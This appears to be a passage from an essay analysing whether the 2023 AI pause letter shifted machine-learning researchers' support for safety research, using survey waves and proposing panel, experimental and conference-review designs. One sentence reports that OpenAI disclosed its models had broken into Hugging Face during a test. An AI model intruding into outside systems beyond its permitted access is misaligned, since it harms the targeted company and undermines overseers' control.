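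Even two perfect samples would show only that opinion changed between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, not what caused the change. Grace and colleagues list other events from that period, including the launch of ChatGPT, the first moves towards regulation and the May 2023 statement on extinction. The American executive order on AI cannot have caused the change, because the president signed it on 30 October, six days after the survey closed, but the months of public debate before it may have contributed.

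The forecasts suggest how much events other than the letter mattered. The date by which respondents expected a 50% chance of HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. New models are a much more plausible reason for researchers to expect faster progress than the pause letter, though the letter may have added to the sense of urgency. Whatever changed their forecasts so quickly could also have changed their opinions about risk and safety research.

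These other causes could hide a backlash as easily as they could be mistaken for one. If GPT-4 raised support for safety research by eight points and the letter lowered it by six, the survey would show a two-point rise. It would show the same rise if GPT-4 raised support by two points and the letter had no effect.

It is also unclear how opinion would have changed if it had continued on its earlier course. Support for more safety research rose by about 20 points in the six years before the 2022 wave, a little over three points a year. At that rate it would have risen about four more points by October 2023, but it rose only two. However, Zhang and colleagues had already found 68% support in 2019, though they defined safety more broadly. If most of the rise had happened by then, support was no longer trending upward when the letter appeared, and the letter could not have slowed it.

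#### A different set of authors

The list of venues grew from two to six in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that researchers from the added venues had similar opinions, but their published comparison covers only forecasts of AI milestone dates. The two groups' dates for HLMI differed by about three months. Researchers can agree about dates and still disagree about safety research, so the comparison should be repeated for the questions about attitudes.

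The membership of the field also changes from year to year. Suppose newcomers replace a third of authors between two survey waves, and are six percentage points more likely to want more safety research than the people they replace. Overall support would then rise by two points even if nobody changed their mind.

A change in who becomes a machine-learning researcher is a weaker explanation for the 2023 figures, because everyone invited that year had published in 2022, before the letter and mostly before ChatGPT. The 2024 wave invited people who had published in 2023, when researchers who entered the field because of ChatGPT would have begun to appear. Comparisons with that wave are therefore more likely to reflect such a change.

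#### No group that missed the letter

To separate the letter's effect from other influences, an analyst would want a comparison group of researchers surveyed over the same months who had not heard of it. If support for safety research rose by eight points in that group and by two among conference authors, the letter would be a plausible reason for the six-point difference.

Almost every machine-learning researcher must have heard about the letter, because it was international news about their own work. An analyst could compare countries where newspapers covered it heavily with countries where they covered it less, but those countries also differ in their AI companies, their politics and their access to ChatGPT. The comparison is also difficult because the 2022 questionnaire asked where respondents took their first degree, not where they lived.

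#### No earlier answers on pace

The question about pace, the closest to what campaigners were asking for, has no earlier figure for comparison. In October 2023, 35% preferred slower progress. That result is equally consistent with a share of 45% at the start of the year, in which case the letter might have caused a serious backlash, and a share of 25%, in which case it might have won many people over.

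Asking researchers today what they would have answered in 2022 would not fill the gap. People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were, so a researcher who has since become alarmed may sincerely believe she was already alarmed in 2022.

### Opposite effects on different people

The letter may have persuaded some researchers and annoyed others. In an invented example, 100 authors answer the question about safety research before and after a campaign.

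| | Want more afterwards | Do not want more afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted more before | 58 | 10 | 68 |
| Did not want more before | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total afterwards | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If an advocacy campaign changed the minds of 22 out of 100 researchers, with twelve coming to support more safety research and ten turning against it, ESPAI would show only that support had risen from 68% to 70%. Those are its actual results for 2022 and 2023. A safety researcher whose head of department was among the ten would have good reason to believe in a backlash, but the survey results would not support her.

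Opposite effects are sometimes visible in the spread of answers. If a campaign pushes some people towards one end of a scale and others towards the other, extreme answers should become more common and middle ones rarer. The full results for safety research show no sign of this.

| Priority for safety research | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Much more | 33% | 34% |
| More | 35% | 36% |
| About the same | 20% | 22% |
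| Less | 9% | 6% |
| Much less | 2% | 2% |

The share who wanted less or much less fell from 11% to 8%. On the misunderstanding question, "almost entirely" stayed at 11% and "hardly at all" went from 3% to 2%. So researchers did not visibly polarize in the months after the letter. If equal numbers of people switched sides in each direction, as in the invented example, the overall distribution would be almost unchanged and this test would not detect the movement.

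### What the 2024 wave adds

In the survey of December 2024, the share of researchers who wanted safety research to have a higher priority was 72%, according to Portfolio.hu. If half of the 1,580 respondents answered the question, as in 2023, the change since 2022 was between a fall of two points and a rise of ten. That makes a lasting drop in support less likely than the 2023 result did alone, because researchers irritated by the 2023 letter might have turned against safety research only after a year or two of campaigning.

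The change between the 2023 and 2024 waves can also serve as a rough check on the change between 2022 and 2023, because the best-known public calls for a pause or a ban came outside the later period, in March 2023 and the autumn of 2025. Support for safety research rose by two points between 2022 and 2023, when the March 2023 letter appeared, and by another two points between 2023 and 2024. If the letter had greatly changed opinion in either direction, the earlier change should have stood out. However, with errors of about three points, either period could contain a modest effect.

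In 2023, Grace and colleagues left out 29 people, or 4%, who had answered "other" to the pace question. If a similar group answered "other" in 2024, it would account for the 3% missing from that year's reported shares. Support for slower progress would then have stayed at 35% while campaigners continued to ask for it.

Portfolio.hu does not report the 2024 answers on HLMI's impact, which would show whether concern rose again after 2023. If the share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance went back up to 48%, the earlier fall would look more like a quirk of the samples. If it stayed near 38%, the 2022 wave would look like the exception.

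AI Impacts collected all these answers before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, before the 2025 statement on superintelligence and before the incidents of 2026. Opinion outside the field seems to have shifted since. According to a Bloomberg article relayed by Insider.gr, people who predict an AI catastrophe appeared to be losing the argument for most of the preceding two years. That changed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test.

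A new ESPAI wave would measure opinion after those events, but isolating the effect of campaigners would be even harder. In September 2026 the starkest warnings came from inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A respondent who became more worried that autumn could have been moved by the incidents, by Hubinger or by a campaigner's book. Repeated headlines about 10% could also draw answers towards that number, since many people start the survey without a precise probability in mind.

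### Designs that could answer the question

#### Returning to the same people

In the invented example, a panel survey would distinguish the ten people who turned against safety research from the twelve who came to support it. AI Impacts began one in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and repeated questions they had answered before. All three surveys came before the pause letter, so showing any effect of the letter would require another round.

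That follow-up round would be small, because each person had answered only some of the questions. The question about safety research had 167 respondents in 2016 and 263 in 2022. If a fifth of people switch sides between rounds, even a complete follow-up of those 263 could reliably detect only a net change of about eight percentage points or more.

Surveying the same people again could measure any shift in opinion after the later campaigns more precisely. In 2023, 1,329 people answered the question about safety research. If AI Impacts can still match their answers to email addresses and half of them reply, it would have about 660 pairs of answers from before and after the 2025 campaigns. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of five percentage points. Two separate samples would need about 1,400 people each to have the same chance.

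Even a large panel would not show why people changed their views, because everyone in it lived through the same events. To find out why, researchers have to control which participants see which material.

#### Showing a ban proposal to a random half

AI Impacts could adapt its 2023 wording test into such an experiment. It could give a random half of respondents a short, accurate summary of a proposal to ban superintelligence instead of an extra example of safety research, and give the other half a text of the same length about computer chips. Because the assignment would be random, any difference between the two groups' answers beyond sampling error would be an effect of the text. With 1,329 respondents, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference in support for safety research.

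To test standing, all respondents would then read the CV of a safety researcher who had never signed anything and say whether they would interview her. Suppose that 40% of those who read about chips would interview her. The number of respondents needed depends on how much the proposal reduces her chances.

| Share who would interview her after reading about the ban | Respondents needed | Invitations at a 15% response rate |
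|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 710 | About 4,700 |
| 35% | About 2,900 | About 19,500 |

A team could find out whether safety researchers get a quarter fewer interviews because of advocacy they take no part in. It would struggle to measure a loss half that size, because that would require more working addresses than the 18,459 AI Impacts had in 2023.

Reading about a ban might also put professors in a bad mood and make them harsher towards every candidate. To check, the team would show some of them a computer vision researcher's CV instead and see whether the text made them harsher towards her too. Detecting a ten-point difference between the text's effects on the two candidates would take about 2,900 people, four times as many as the basic version.

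However large the sample, the experiment would measure the effect of one more reminder, not of several years of campaigning, because almost every respondent has already heard calls for a pause. If the damage happened in 2023 and is now complete, it would affect both halves of the sample equally, and the difference between them would be zero.

#### Comparing matched profiles

Another approach is to show respondents pairs of fictional researchers and ask which they would rather hire or write a paper with. The survey would randomly vary each researcher's subject, citations, university and public statements. Because the subject and the statements vary independently, the answers could be used to estimate the penalty for studying loss of control separately from the penalty for having called for a ban.

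Each person can judge several pairs of invented colleagues, so 400 respondents might make 2,000 choices. These provide less information than choices from 2,000 different people, since someone who dislikes safety research will tend to reject it every time. The method also makes it easier to be honest, because a respondent who rejects the safety researcher can give her citations as the reason. But the choices are hypothetical, and a professor might choose differently when paying a real salary.

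#### Protecting honest answers

Some researchers may be unwilling to admit that they avoid safety researchers. In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Half of them see four harmless statements, such as "I review more than ten papers a year". The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I would rather not write a paper with someone who works on AI safety". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.3, about 20% of respondents agree with the fifth statement.

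This privacy requires a large sample, because differences in how people answer the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If individual totals typically differ from the average by about one, a team would need about 3,100 people to detect reluctance that affects 10% of the field, which is more than the 2,778 in ESPAI's largest wave.

#### Using conference records

Reviewers' scores would show how researchers treat safety work when their judgment affects whether a paper is accepted. The ICLR conference, one of the six venues from which ESPAI recruited respondents, publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers. An analyst could compare scores for safety papers with scores for other papers submitted at the same time, before and after March 2023. The other papers would be the comparison group that the surveys lack, since new models and the growth of the field affected authors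 on every subject.

If safety papers' scores fell relative to other papers' scores, the cause could be an influx of inexperienced authors who lowered the quality of the papers. ICLR also hides authors' names from reviewers, so the scores could show prejudice against the subject but not against a particular person who studies it.
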